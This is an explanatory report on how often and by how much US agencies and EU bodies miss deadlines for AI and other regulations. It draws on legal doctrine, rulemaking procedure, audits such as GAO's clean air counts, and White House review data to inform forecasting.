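# How late AI regulations arrive after their mandated deadlines: the record and its use in forecasting

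## What does it mean for an AI rule to be late?

Laws and executive orders on artificial intelligence (AI) often name a date by which a government body must issue a rule, a technical standard or a piece of guidance. Legislatures usually pass a statute in general terms and leave the details to an agency with more expertise, sometimes setting a deadline to limit delay. Agencies miss many of these deadlines, in AI as in other fields, and lawmakers move or revoke others. In the simplest sense, lateness is the number of days between a deadline and the action it required. But a single rule can have half a dozen dates attached to it, so the count depends on which deadline and which action are used.

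### Who sets the date, and how far it binds

Congress sets no deadline for most US rules. Only about 8 percent of rulemakings have a statutory deadline, a date in a law by which an agency must act, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018). Where a law requires a rule but gives no date, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on federal rulemaking, requires only that the agency act within "a reasonable time". Courts give agencies considerable leeway under that standard. In the 1984 case that established the usual six-factor test for unreasonable delay, the judges let a five-year delay stand. Congress can also suggest a time frame without requiring it, as in an immigration statute that records its "sense" that officials should process applications within 180 days. A judge may weigh such a time frame against a slow agency, but the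 agency has no duty to meet it.

A true statutory deadline has more force, though how much depends on the court. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, the Tenth Circuit appeals court held that judges must order a late agency to act, because under the APA they "shall" compel action unlawfully withheld. The appeals court in Washington, D.C. treats a missed deadline as one consideration among several. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, it declined to enforce a 180-day limit that the Food and Drug Administration admitted breaking repeatedly, because a win for one drug maker would only have pushed the others back in the queue. Sylvester (2024), who favours the Tenth Circuit's approach, found the lower courts still divided.

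A plaintiff who wins a suit over a late rule gets little more than another deadline, because a court can order an agency to act but cannot dictate the rule's content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Administrative Agencies and Claims of Unreasonable Delay* (2013). The new date is a court deadline, which a judge orders or the parties set in a settlement. Agencies meet court deadlines considerably more often than statutory ones, as Atherley (2015) found in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*. The Congressional Research Service report also notes that a rule issued after its statutory deadline still has the force of law. Wu (2025) gives the practical reason in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*. If missing the deadline ended an agency's power to write the rule, an agency that never wanted to write it would welcome that result.

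Congress occasionally adds a penalty, called a hammer provision, that takes effect without a lawsuit if an agency misses its deadline. A 1984 waste law banned certain disposal methods if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to regulate them in time. A 1990 law on food labels made proposed rules binding if the final rules did not appear within 24 months. Hammer provisions seem to work fairly well, but also to make agencies rush the rules and neglect other duties.

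Presidents also set deadlines, by executive order. These are less durable because a later president can generally revoke or change any earlier order, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*. Agencies set dates for themselves too. They write some into their own regulations, and Mastrodimos (2023) argues that citizens may sue over those as well. Far more appear in the Unified Agenda, the government's regular list of planned rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2024) describes it as an early sign of what agencies plan to issue and when. Its target dates are plans, so an agency that misses one does not break the law.

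### From statute to enforcement in the United States

A rule begins with a statute or an order. Agency staff then draft the regulatory text and a preamble that sets out the rule's legal basis, the reasons for each provision and the alternatives. Drafting has no fixed length, and a complex proposal may take years.

If the agency or the White House considers the draft significant, it goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which checks the cost-benefit analysis, compares the rule with the president's policies and circulates it among other agencies. This White House review can last 90 days, or 120 with an extension. An executive order of February 2025 extended it to independent commissions such as the Federal Trade Commission, and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) sets out their obligations. *The Reg Map* (2020),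 a chart of the process by the consulting firm ICF, predates the order and lists these commissions as exempt.

The agency next publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, and invites public comment. The comment period is typically at least 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026); the executive order that governs White House review recommends 60. Agency staff must answer every significant issue the comments raise. They then write the final rule, send it to OIRA for another review if it is significant, and publish it.

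A published rule becomes legally binding on its effective date, generally at least 30 days after publication, or 60 for "major" rules. An agency can give companies a later compliance date for some or all of the requirements. The enforcement date, from which the authorities can punish breaches, may come later still. An agency may also decide to hold back enforcement of a law already in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *A Primer on the Reviewability of Agency Delay and Enforcement Discretion* treats this as a different kind of delay from missing a deadline to issue a rule.

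Many statutory deadlines leave little slack for an agency working at ordinary speed. *The Reg Map* advises agencies to allow at least 90 days for the review of a significant final rule. Two reviews of that length, one of the proposal and one of the final rule, and a 60-day comment period take 240 days. A statute that requires a final rule within one year therefore leaves 125 days to draft the proposal, read the comments and write the final text. The average rulemaking lasts between one and two years, and many statutory deadlines allow about the same.

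Agencies can sometimes act without first taking public comments. Guidance needs no comment period, so a mandate for AI guidance can run on a much shorter timetable than a mandate for an AI rule. An agency with "good cause" can also issue an interim final rule, which binds at once, and take comments afterwards. A statutory deadline alone is not good cause, but courts have sometimes accepted it as such when the date was very close and the statute was complicated.

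### How the EU AI Act differs

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets both companies' duties and the dates they start, so no agency has to publish a final rule first. Other bodies must separately put in place what is needed for compliance. The European Commission writes guidelines, member states appoint national authorities, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, draft harmonised standards at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

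Delay therefore affects companies differently in the US and the EU. When a US agency is late with a rule, companies usually have no new duties until it arrives. Under the AI Act, a duty starts on its set date even if the relevant standard doesn't exist yet, and companies must then work out for themselves what compliance means. Only lawmakers can prevent this, by changing the date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did so for the Act's rules on high-risk systems. It moved the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as AI in hiring or credit assessment, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Its preamble cites late standards, late guidance and the late appointment of national authorities as the reasons. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took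 effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the two original start dates.

In Europe, too, a rule can take effect before enforcement begins. Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### Four outcomes and an invented rule

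A measure is on time if the responsible body takes the required action by the deadline, and late if the deadline passes first. It is postponed if the lawmaker or authority in charge moves the date before it arrives, so that nobody formally misses a deadline. It is cancelled if someone revokes the duty or withdraws the rule before the rule takes effect. Bertelli and Doherty (2019) point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that non-compliance can include never issuing a required rule. Such a rule is late for as long as the duty remains in law, even if it seems unlikely ever to appear.

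Whether a rule is late or postponed depends on whether its deadline passed before it was extended. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline to deliver the standards for high-risk AI. In June 2025 the Commission gave them until August, and they missed that too, as the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025) records. The standards were late because the extension came after the first deadline had passed. The companies' duties were postponed rather than late because lawmakers moved their date before it arrived.

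Other cases are hard to classify. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt a binding template for companies' plans for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. Researchers could record this either as a cancelled measure and a new duty or as a single measure that was weakened and postponed.

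How late a rule is can depend heavily on how lateness is measured. Suppose that Congress passes an AI Incident Reporting Act on 1 March 2023 and gives an agency one year to publish a proposed rule and two years to publish the final one.

| Stage | Deadline in the statute | Actual date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | 1 March 2024 | 28 February 2024 | On time, by two days |
| Final rule | 1 March 2025 | 1 March 2026 | Late, by 365 days |
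| Effective date | None | 30 April 2026 | No deadline to miss |
| Enforcement date | None | 1 March 2027 | No deadline to miss |

The agency can say that the proposal met its deadline, an AI company can complain that the final rule came a year late, and both would be right. Companies did not face penalties for hiding incidents until four years after the Act passed, and no deadline covered the last of those years. If Congress had moved the final rule's deadline to 1 March 2026 in January 2025, every actual date in the table would be the same, but the final rule would count as postponed by a year and its lateness would be zero.

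Researchers have to decide what makes a rule late before they can count late rules. Atherley counted interim final rules as final. Where the records gave only a month, he dated the agency's action to the 1st and the deadline to the 15th, which favors the agency.

### Base rates and unfinished rules

A forecaster can begin estimating whether a promised AI rule will arrive on time by looking at what happened to similar rules. The past cases similar enough to be informative are the reference class, and the share of them in which the event occurred is the base rate. If agencies missed 30 of 50 comparable deadlines, the base rate of lateness is 60 percent. The forecaster then adjusts that figure up or down for the facts of the particular rule.

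It is hard to decide which past deadlines are comparable to those for AI rules. Atherley collected about 4,320 statutory deadlines from the Unified Agendas. Nearly 2,600 were direct mandates, in which a law orders an agency to do something specific. The rest were periodic reviews, such as the regular updating of energy-efficiency rules, and procedural limits, such as the time allowed for answering a petition to protect a species. A first rule under a new AI statute plainly resembles the direct mandates, so including the reviews and petitions would make the comparison group larger but less relevant. Limiting the group to AI rules would leave few cases.

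Cases also drop out because only about 2,700 of Atherley's deadlines had usable compliance data. Where he could, he also left out rules that lawsuits had delayed or whose delay Congress had approved, which removes many postponed measures from the count.

A study can understate delays if it averages only the rules that were finished before it ended. Suppose that five rules are due on 1 January 2022 and a researcher stops counting two years later. By then three rules have come out, 3, 9 and 15 months late, so their average delay is 9 months. The other two eventually come out 36 and 60 months late, which makes the true average almost 25 months. The study's dates were all correct, but its average was too low because the two slowest rules did not yet have completion dates to include.

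Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning the researcher knows that each rule is at least 24 months late but not how late it will finally be. The share of late rules is already certain, because all five missed their deadline. The median delay of 15 months is also certain, because both unfinished rules must rank above it. The average delay cannot be calculated until both are finished.

Published figures have this weakness too. Wu cites the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who calculated an average of about 386 days between deadline and "actual completion". Such an average excludes any rule without a completion date. Wu also cites reports of EPA rules that are more than twenty years overdue and still have not been issued. If one rule that was twenty years late were added to fifty issued exactly on their deadlines, the average delay would rise from zero to 143 days.

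An average over only the rules published so far is most distorted for recent deadlines. If a deadline passed six months before the count, any rule published since then can be at most six months late. Most deadlines for AI rules are only a few years old, so this average will tend to understate the delay.

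## How often do US agencies miss rulemaking deadlines, and by how much?

US agencies miss slightly more than half of the deadlines that Congress sets for their rules, and the late rules arrive one to two years after the deadline on average. Both figures vary widely. Agencies met more than 70 percent of the deadlines that fell due in 2000, but the EPA met only about one in nine under the main parts of a 1990 clean air law. Much of the evidence is also old, and what appears to be the most recent count covering all agencies ends in 2014.

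### The broadest count

Atherley made that count, and the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, published it in 2015. He searched the Unified Agendas for rules with a statutory deadline and wrote a script to copy the details of each entry, including the action the law required, the due date and the dates of the agency's actions. If a rule appeared in several editions, he kept only the latest entry. He treated a deadline as met if the agency took the required action by the due date.

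Atherley had usable dates for 2,684 deadlines, about 490 for proposed rules and 2,200 for final rules. Agencies missed 52.6 percent of them. They missed 54.0 percent of the 1,892 direct mandates, which are the closest match for a first rule under a new AI statute, and 49.4 percent of the 792 periodic reviews and procedural limits. Atherley found this difference unsurprising, because direct mandates probably leave agencies less time and are harder to predict.

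The percentages imply about 1,410 missed deadlines, which matches the "more than 1,400" in Atherley's introduction. In his conclusion he writes "nearly 1,300", which looks like a mistake, since about 1,270 is the number of deadlines agencies met.

Among the ten agencies with the most deadlines, the EPA met the largest share, 64.5 percent, followed by the Department of the Interior at 63 percent. Five of the ten (Transportation, Agriculture, Energy, Defense and Homeland Security) met only 39 to 41 percent. The Department of Commerce, which includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology, met between 52 and 66 percent in each of the four presidential terms between 1996 and 2012.

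The share of deadlines that agencies met also varied by presidential term and from year to year. The number of deadlines doesn't explain the yearly variation. In 2000, 188 deadlines fell due, the most in any year, and agencies met over 70 percent of them. In 2011, 180 fell due and agencies met fewer than 35 percent. Many of the 2011 deadlines came from two major 2010 laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, which required hundreds of new and complicated measures on ambitious timetables.

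Atherley defined "met" generously. He counted interim final rules and several hundred less common types of action as final. Where an entry gave only a month, he dated actions to the 1st and deadlines to the 15th, which could hide short delays. For example, if a rule was due on 3 June and came out on 28 June, but the Agenda recorded only the month for both, he would have scored the agency as on time. Stricter coding would have produced a compliance rate below 47.4 percent.

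The missing records could affect the result more than the coding. Atherley found nearly 3,800 deadlines for proposed or final rules, but about 1,100 of them had no usable compliance data. The share missed would fall from 53 percent to 37 percent if agencies met all 1,100, and rise to about two-thirds if they missed them all. The true figure is probably above 53 percent, because Atherley left out entries that lacked the dates he needed, and a rule that an agency never issued has no completion date.

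### How late are the late rules?

Atherley counted missed deadlines but did not measure the delays, so a rule that is a day late counts the same as one that is ten years late. In *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, Gersen and O'Connell (2008) measured the delays, also using the Unified Agenda. They found a mean delay of about 386 days for all actions and about 508 days for significant ones, according to the footnote that Wu quotes.

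The same footnote gives standard errors of about 17 and 49 days. These imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly 353 to 419 days for all actions and 413 to 603 days for significant ones, so significant rules very probably run later than the rest. A standard error measures the precision of the average, and the delays of individual rules vary far more. If the 386-day mean came from 1,000 actions, for instance, a standard error of 17 days would imply a standard deviation of more than 500 days. A forecaster who expected a particular rule to be 386 days late would usually be wrong by many months.

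The footnote doesn't make clear whether the 386-day mean covers every completed action or only the late ones. If it covers only the late ones, their average delay was about 13 months. If it covers every completed action, and half of them were on time and counted as zero days, the late half averaged about 772 days late, or just over two years. The footnote also gives no median, which would probably be lower than the mean because a few extremely late rules can raise an average substantially.

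The record is more detailed for one law, the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. In *Clean Air Act* (2005), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the EPA had carried out the law's parts on air-quality standards, toxic pollutants and acid rain. GAO listed everything these three parts required of the EPA, had agency officials check the list, and recorded what the agency had done by April 2005. Of the 452 required actions, 338 had statutory deadlines that had passed by then.

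| When the EPA finished | Actions | Running share of the 338 |
|---|---|---|
| By the deadline | 37 | 11% |
| Up to 12 months late | 75 | 33% |
| 13 to 24 months late | 87 | 59% |
| 25 to 36 months late | 56 | 75% |
| More than 36 months late | 38 | 87% |
| Still unfinished in April 2005 | 45 | |

The EPA finished 256 actions late, by an average of about 24 months. The average delay was 24 months for air-quality standards, 25 for toxic pollutants and 15 for acid rain. The median delay for all 301 missed deadlines must be between 13 and 24 months, however long the EPA took to finish the 45 actions that were still incomplete.

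Gersen and O'Connell's figure implies an average delay of close to 24 months for late actions if it includes on-time ones, and a little over 12 months if it does not. The EPA's 24-month average is only weak evidence for the first reading, because the agency had an unusually heavy workload under the 1990 law and may have run later than others. A range of one to two years for the average late rule allows for both readings.

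The GAO figures are an imperfect guide to rules because the 338 actions also included studies, guidance and reports to Congress. The actions varied greatly in size, too. For example, the auditors counted the EPA's review of every state's plan for meeting an air-quality standard as one action. The running shares in the table are slightly too low if some unfinished actions had only just missed their deadlines, because the EPA could still have completed those within a year or two.

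### Why other counts are higher

The EPA missed 89 percent of its deadlines in the GAO count. Wu gives a lower figure, 76 percent (256 of 338), but counts only the actions that the agency finished late and omits the 45 that were overdue and still unfinished.

A second audit found an even worse record for toxic air pollution. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports that the EPA had met 12 requirements on time and 202 late, and that another 89 were overdue. Excluding 150 requirements that were not yet due, the agency had missed the deadline for 96 percent. GAO reported that the EPA completed its emissions standards for large stationary sources, such as factories, about four years late. That figure may refer to when the EPA finished the whole set rather than to the average delay for each standard, which could explain why the earlier audit found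 a shorter average delay, 25 months, for toxic pollutants.

The EPA has a poor record here but the best record among the large agencies in Atherley's study, probably in part because GAO started from the statute and Atherley from the Unified Agenda, where agencies list the rules they plan. A list made from a statute includes duties that the agency has abandoned. For example, the EPA had decided not to carry out two of the acid rain requirements and had set aside 15 rules, due between 1999 and 2003, on products such as spray paints and cleaning solvents. An agency's own list may leave out duties like these, or include them without the dates that Atherley needed.

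The data also cover different periods. Some of the clean air deadlines fell in the early 1990s, before Atherley's main data begin. He estimated that agencies met fewer than 21 percent of their deadlines before 1995, but warned that the records for those years were poor.

Agencies also tend to miss deadlines from the same law together, because the same staff often have to write all the rules. The toxic pollutant part of the 1990 law required standards for 174 categories of pollution source and accounted for 229 of GAO's 338 deadlines. The EPA met 6 percent of those 229 deadlines and 22 percent of the others. Because two-thirds of the cases come from one overloaded program, the 338 deadlines are much weaker evidence about agencies in general than 338 deadlines from unrelated laws would be.

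The Affordable Care Act's record was closer to the overall average, even though the law also set many deadlines at once. According to Atherley, the American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, reported in June 2012 that agencies had missed 47 percent of the law's deadlines. In 2013, the health policy commentator Avik Roy used an unpublished Congressional Research Service memo to estimate that about half of the required regulations were late or unfinished. Both counts were made within about three years of the law's passage, too early to measure how late the slowest rules would be.

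Atherley also cites the advocacy group Public Citizen, which looked at 159 regulations with statutory deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had failed to complete 78 percent of the required actions on time. Atherley's overall figure is lower, at 53 percent, partly because 2011 was an exceptionally bad year. Agencies missed more than 65 percent of that year's deadlines in his data, so the choice of year accounts for about half of the gap or more.

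Agencies' record under the Dodd-Frank Act is the hardest to establish. Wu writes that the Act required more than 400 rules within one year of its passage in 2010, and that agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023. The figures come from a "Burden Tracker" on the website of the House Financial Services Committee. The 224 include rules that were not yet final, and the tracker's total does not show how many were final.

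There are also reasons to doubt the other numbers. Atherley found only 180 deadlines due in 2011 under all federal laws, which is hard to reconcile with 400 rules due by July of that year under Dodd-Frank alone. Some of the Act's rules probably had later deadlines or none. The tracker's date of May 2023 may also be when someone last consulted it, rather than when the committee last updated it. The figures show that agencies were slow to carry out the Act, but they can't be used to calculate the rate of missed deadlines. Some of the agencies and legislators involved argued at the time that the deadlines were too short.

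Differences in scope and method explain most of the range in missed-deadline rates, from about half to about nine-tenths. The lower figures come from broad samples or from a law's first few years, and may exclude rules that were never issued. The highest come from a single agency under one demanding law and include unfinished work. Atherley's 54 percent is the better starting point for a single new rule from an agency with a normal workload. If the rule is one of dozens that a large new law requires from the same office, the chance of a missed deadline is probably well above that.

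### Counts since 2014

Legal scholars still rely on Atherley's figures. In 2023 Mastrodimos cited his total of more than 1,400 missed deadlines, and *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) also used it. Bertelli and Doherty's 2019 study uses data only from 1995 to 2012. The general picture had changed little in the decades before these studies. In 1978 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, found "a substantial degree of noncompliance" with every statutory time limit it examined, as Wu notes.

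Sylvester's example of delay is the REAL ID Act, a 2005 law on identity cards. Its enforcement date was May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline. The government repeatedly postponed enforcement, which is different from issuing a rule 17 years late. Collections of striking cases often mix these two kinds of delay.

The fullest recent counts concern road safety. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) examined 22 rules that Congress had ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to write in laws of 2012 and 2015. According to the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety's page *NHTSA facing implementation backlog on mandated safety rules*, the agency had finished six by 11 April 2022, all of them late. The other 16 were still unfinished more than six years after the newer law and almost ten after the older one. NHTSA completed all 19 reports that the same laws required,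 nearly all of them late.

By December 2024, NHTSA had completed 38 of the 57 rules required by the 2012 and 2015 laws and a third law from 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. The figure comes from NHTSA's *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024), one of a series that the 2021 law requires the agency to send to Congress. The completion rate had apparently risen from 27 percent to 67 percent in under three years.

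Much of this improvement probably comes from counting a different list of rules. GAO excluded rules that involved no substantive policy decision or made only a minor change. It counted 22 rules, and the 2021 law added 11 more by Kids and Car Safety's count, for a total of 33. NHTSA's list has 57, so it seems to include about 24 others. If NHTSA had finished all 24, it had finished only 14 of the remaining 33, or 42 percent. The completion figure also treats a rule finished eight years late the same as one finished on time.

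The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, has a backlog from the same period. FMCSA's *Statutory Rulemakings Report to Congress* (2026) lists rules from the 2012 and 2015 laws that were still outstanding in a reporting period ending in February 2026, more than ten years after the later law passed.

Both agencies belong to the Department of Transportation, which already had one of the weaker records in Atherley's data, so their backlogs probably overstate how often agencies as a whole miss deadlines. But the backlogs suggest that long delays remained common after 2014, and that a rule several years overdue may remain unissued for several more.

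Agencies also miss deadlines for simpler tasks. In a June 2026 report, GAO examined 311 international agreements and other instruments that the State Department had reported to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. The department had reported nearly a third of them late, according to the website Legis1, and missed a 120-day deadline for publishing them about half the time. Sending or publishing an existing document requires no public comment period and little drafting, so the difficulty of writing rules cannot be the only cause of missed deadlines. Agencies may therefore miss deadlines for reports or guidance more often than one would expect.

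### How long does a rule ordinarily take?

A rule can be a year late because the agency was slow or because Congress allowed too little time. Studies of how long rules take help separate these causes, but they don't measure lateness. A rule with no deadline can take ten years without being late, and a very quick rulemaking can still miss a 90-day deadline.

Agencies take an average of 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one, according to earlier research that Atherley cites. That average excludes the work before the proposal, which can take years for a complex rule. Economically significant rules, broadly those with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, take longer. They took 2.4 years on average, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*. Those finished in 2015 averaged 3.4 years, and those finished in 2016 averaged 3.8 years.

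At that pace, an agency is very likely to miss a one-year deadline for a costly rule. If it started work on the day the statute passed and took the average 2.4 years, it would finish about 510 days late. That is almost the same as Gersen and O'Connell's 508-day mean for significant actions. The match is partly luck, because the two groups of rules and the periods differ, but the calculation shows that an agency can be this late while working at its normal speed.

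Researchers disagree about whether rulemaking has become slower. Many legal scholars believe that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies can no longer issue the rules they need within a reasonable time. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee compared Department of the Interior rules from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification. The department could still issue large numbers of rules relatively quickly. Their earlier study of rules from across the government, from the 1980s to 2006, also found no strong evidence of ossification.

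These findings can be consistent with Public Citizen's. Yackee and Yackee included Interior's ordinary rules, whereas Public Citizen measured only rules with large economic effects, and the slowest years in its data came later. The average completion time for rules finished in a given year also rises when agencies clear a backlog of old ones, even if new rules haven't slowed. An AI rule that imposed large costs on industry would more closely resemble the rules Public Citizen measured, so a forecaster should allow more than two years for it, whatever deadline the statute sets.

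Forecasters can also use the target dates that agencies publish in the Unified Agenda. Unlike statutory deadlines, these dates take account of the agency's progress so far, but they have a poor record. *Reinventing the Regulatory Agenda* (Groseclose 1994) followed the EPA's clean air rules through seven editions of the Agenda between October 1989 and October 1992. The EPA missed 86 percent of its target dates for proposed rules, by almost five months on average. It missed its dates for final rules by nearly four months on average, even though those rules were closer to completion and should have been easier to predict.

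The average miss of four or five months is for each target date, not for each rule. The EPA revised more than 80 percent of the dates, and the new date was on average almost six months later than the old one. A rule that slips by six months in four successive editions of the Agenda is two years late by its original date. Rules with a statutory deadline slipped about as often as rules without one. The EPA described its dates as "honest estimates" rather than commitments, but Groseclose considered most of them unrealistic. His study is more than thirty years old and covers one office over three years, two of them unusually busy because of the 1990 law. Even so, it is a good reason to treat a new Agenda date as an early estimate that the agency will probably revise.

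The table below collects the counts. The shares are not directly comparable, because the researchers drew different samples and treated unfinished rules differently.

| Study | Sample | Share missed | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atherley, all deadlines | 2,684 deadlines, all agencies, 1995–2014 | 52.6% | Not measured |
| Atherley, direct mandates | 1,892 of the above | 54.0% | Not measured |
| Gersen and O'Connell, as Wu quotes them | Completed actions with deadlines in the Unified Agenda | – | Mean of 386 days; 508 for significant actions |
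| GAO, clean air | 338 EPA deadlines under the 1990 law, to April 2005 | 89%, including 45 unfinished | Mean of about 24 months for the 256 finished late |
| Second GAO audit, in Government Executive | 303 air toxics requirements already due | 96%, including 89 unfinished | About 4 years for the large-source standards |
| American Action Forum, in Atherley | Affordable Care Act deadlines, to June 2012 | 47% | – |
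| Public Citizen (2012), in Atherley | 159 regulations with deadlines in 2011 | 78% | – |
| House committee tracker, in Wu | More than 400 Dodd-Frank rules | Unknown; 224 written, not all final | – |
| GAO, traffic safety | 22 NHTSA rules from laws of 2012 and 2015, to April 2022 | None finished on time; 6 late, 16 unfinished | – |
| Groseclose | EPA's own target dates for proposed clean air rules, 1989–1992 | 86% | Mean of almost 5 months per date |

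## Do public comments, White House review and short staffing make rules late?

Late US rules arrive one to two years after their deadlines on average. The public comment period usually explains little of this delay because it adds only a few weeks. Each White House review adds about two and a half months, and far more for a few contested rules. Thin staff and heavy workloads slow both agencies and White House reviewers. But the biggest problem is often that Congress allowed too little time.

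### Public comments

A 60-day comment period makes up 10 to 12 percent of the 500 to 600 days that agencies take on average to finalize a proposal. If an agency extends the period by 30 days, the final rule will probably come out up to 30 days later. The agency announces the closing date, so a forecaster can add the extra days to the expected publication date.

The number of comments affects a rule's timing less than their content does. Agency staff must answer every significant issue, but only once, however many people raise it. If a campaign sends 100,000 copies of one letter, staff mostly have to sort them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, many of them form letters or fakes. It proposed the repeal in May and adopted it in December. This shows that even millions of comments need not delay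 a rule for long, although it was an easy case because the commission's majority was set on repeal and did not need White House approval.

One technical comment can take an agency longer to address than a mass comment campaign. If a trade association shows that the agency underestimated the cost of compliance, the agency's economists may have to redo their analysis. If the agency then changes the rule in ways nobody could have foreseen from the proposal, it generally has to publish a new proposal and take comments again, or risk losing in court. A second comment period and another White House review would typically take about 140 days, not counting any redrafting.

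The overall effect of comments is hard to measure. Atherley did not record comment counts, and a simple correlation between comments and delay would mislead anyway, because costly and controversial rules attract more comments and would take longer even if nobody commented.

A significant rule takes 500 to 600 days on average. Subtracting 60 days for comments and 80 for White House review leaves 360 to 460 days for staff to read the comments, revise the analysis and write the final rule. That is a rough ceiling on the time they spend handling comments on an average rule. If comments account for half of this work and an unusually difficult set doubles that half, the rule comes out six or seven months later. Comments could therefore delay some rules substantially, but a forecaster can't infer the delay from the number of comments.

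### White House review

An agency generally cannot publish a significant rule until OIRA approves it, so an objection from OIRA or another agency can delay it. The table shows how long these reviews took in selected years. Crews (2026) compiled the figures from government data for *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of regulation from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

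| Year | Reviews completed | Average length in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2,523 | 29 |
| 2000 | 582 | 62 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
| 2015 | 415 | 88 |
| 2017 | 237 | 68 |
| 2020 | 669 | 70 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

The early reviews were probably quick because many of the rules were minor. A 1993 executive order limited review to significant rules, and the number of reviews fell from 2,167 that year to 831 the next.

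Most significant rules go through OIRA review twice, which takes about five months in total at the 2025 average. Agencies can plan for that time, so reviews add delay when they run longer than usual. In 2013, the slowest year between 1991 and 2025, the average review took 79 days longer than in 2011. A rule that lost this much time in both reviews came out about five months later than it otherwise would have, which is still less than half of the average late rule's delay.

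The official limit of 90 to 120 days on White House review has little force. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) describes a report by the consultant Curtis Copeland for the Administrative Conference. OIRA interprets the executive order as allowing agencies to request indefinite extensions, apparently often asks them to do so, and faces no penalty for finishing late. The number of agencies with average review times above 90 days rose from two in 2011 to seven in 2012 and seventeen in the first half of 2013.

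Copeland also found that the true delays may be longer than the recorded ones. Agency employees told him that OIRA sometimes reviewed drafts informally before accepting them, and that this time did not count toward the limit. There was also some evidence that OIRA recorded drafts as received after the date agencies submitted them.

His interviewees attributed the slowdown to White House worries about issuing divisive rules before the 2012 election, more requests for data, a wider definition of "significant", consultation with other agencies and fewer OIRA staff. These causes are plausible, but interviews can't show how many days each one added.

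A few reviews last far longer than the averages. *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* (2014), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, counted 105 rules under review on 25 March 2014. Of these, 21 had been there for more than a year and 14 for more than two. An EPA proposal on reporting nanoscale materials had been there for more than three. The center took such cases as a sign of hard-to-resolve conflicts with the president's policies. A count on a single day exaggerates how common they are, because a three-year review is far more likely than a three-week one to be under way that day. The 21 rules are equal to only about 5 percent of the number of reviews OIRA completed in 2014.

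OIRA records a review's length only when the review ends, so long delays raise the annual average only once the office clears the old drafts. Between June 2013 and March 2014, the number of rules under review fell from 141 to 105, and the number that had waited for more than a year fell from 38 to 21. Clearing this backlog may partly explain the high average for 2014.

White House review of most rules began in 1981, early in the period when Yackee and Yackee expected rulemaking to be slower. They found only weak signs of a slowdown at the Department of the Interior, which is some evidence against review having a large effect on ordinary rules.

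Two changes in 2025 could affect review times in opposite ways. The White House gave independent commissions until 21 April to begin submitting their significant rules to OIRA at every stage, including the advance notices that sometimes precede a proposal. OIRA had more agencies to deal with, but it completed fewer reviews than in 2024, and the average length fell slightly. In an October memo, OIRA promised faster reviews for deregulation. E&E News' *White House sets new deadlines for Trump’s deregulatory agenda* gives the limits as 28 days for deregulatory actions and 14 days for repeals of rules that are unlawful on their face. According to The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025), the memo also encourages agencies to skip public comment when repealing rules they consider unlawful.

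The shorter limits would help an agency repeal an AI rule, but not impose new duties on AI companies. By Crews's count, OIRA's reviews in 2025 took an average of 40 days for economically significant rules and 89 days for other rules. The October memo came too late to explain much of that difference.

### Staffing and workload

The best evidence on staffing concerns OIRA itself. In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) analyzed more than 22,000 rules that the office had reviewed. They found that politics affected how long reviews took, but that reviews also took longer when OIRA had too few staff and too much work. Limited capacity also made it harder for presidents to speed up the rules they cared about most. This is a reason to doubt that the 2025 limits will hold when the office is busy. E&E News reported that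 agencies were already missing the target dates in the administration's own regulatory agenda.

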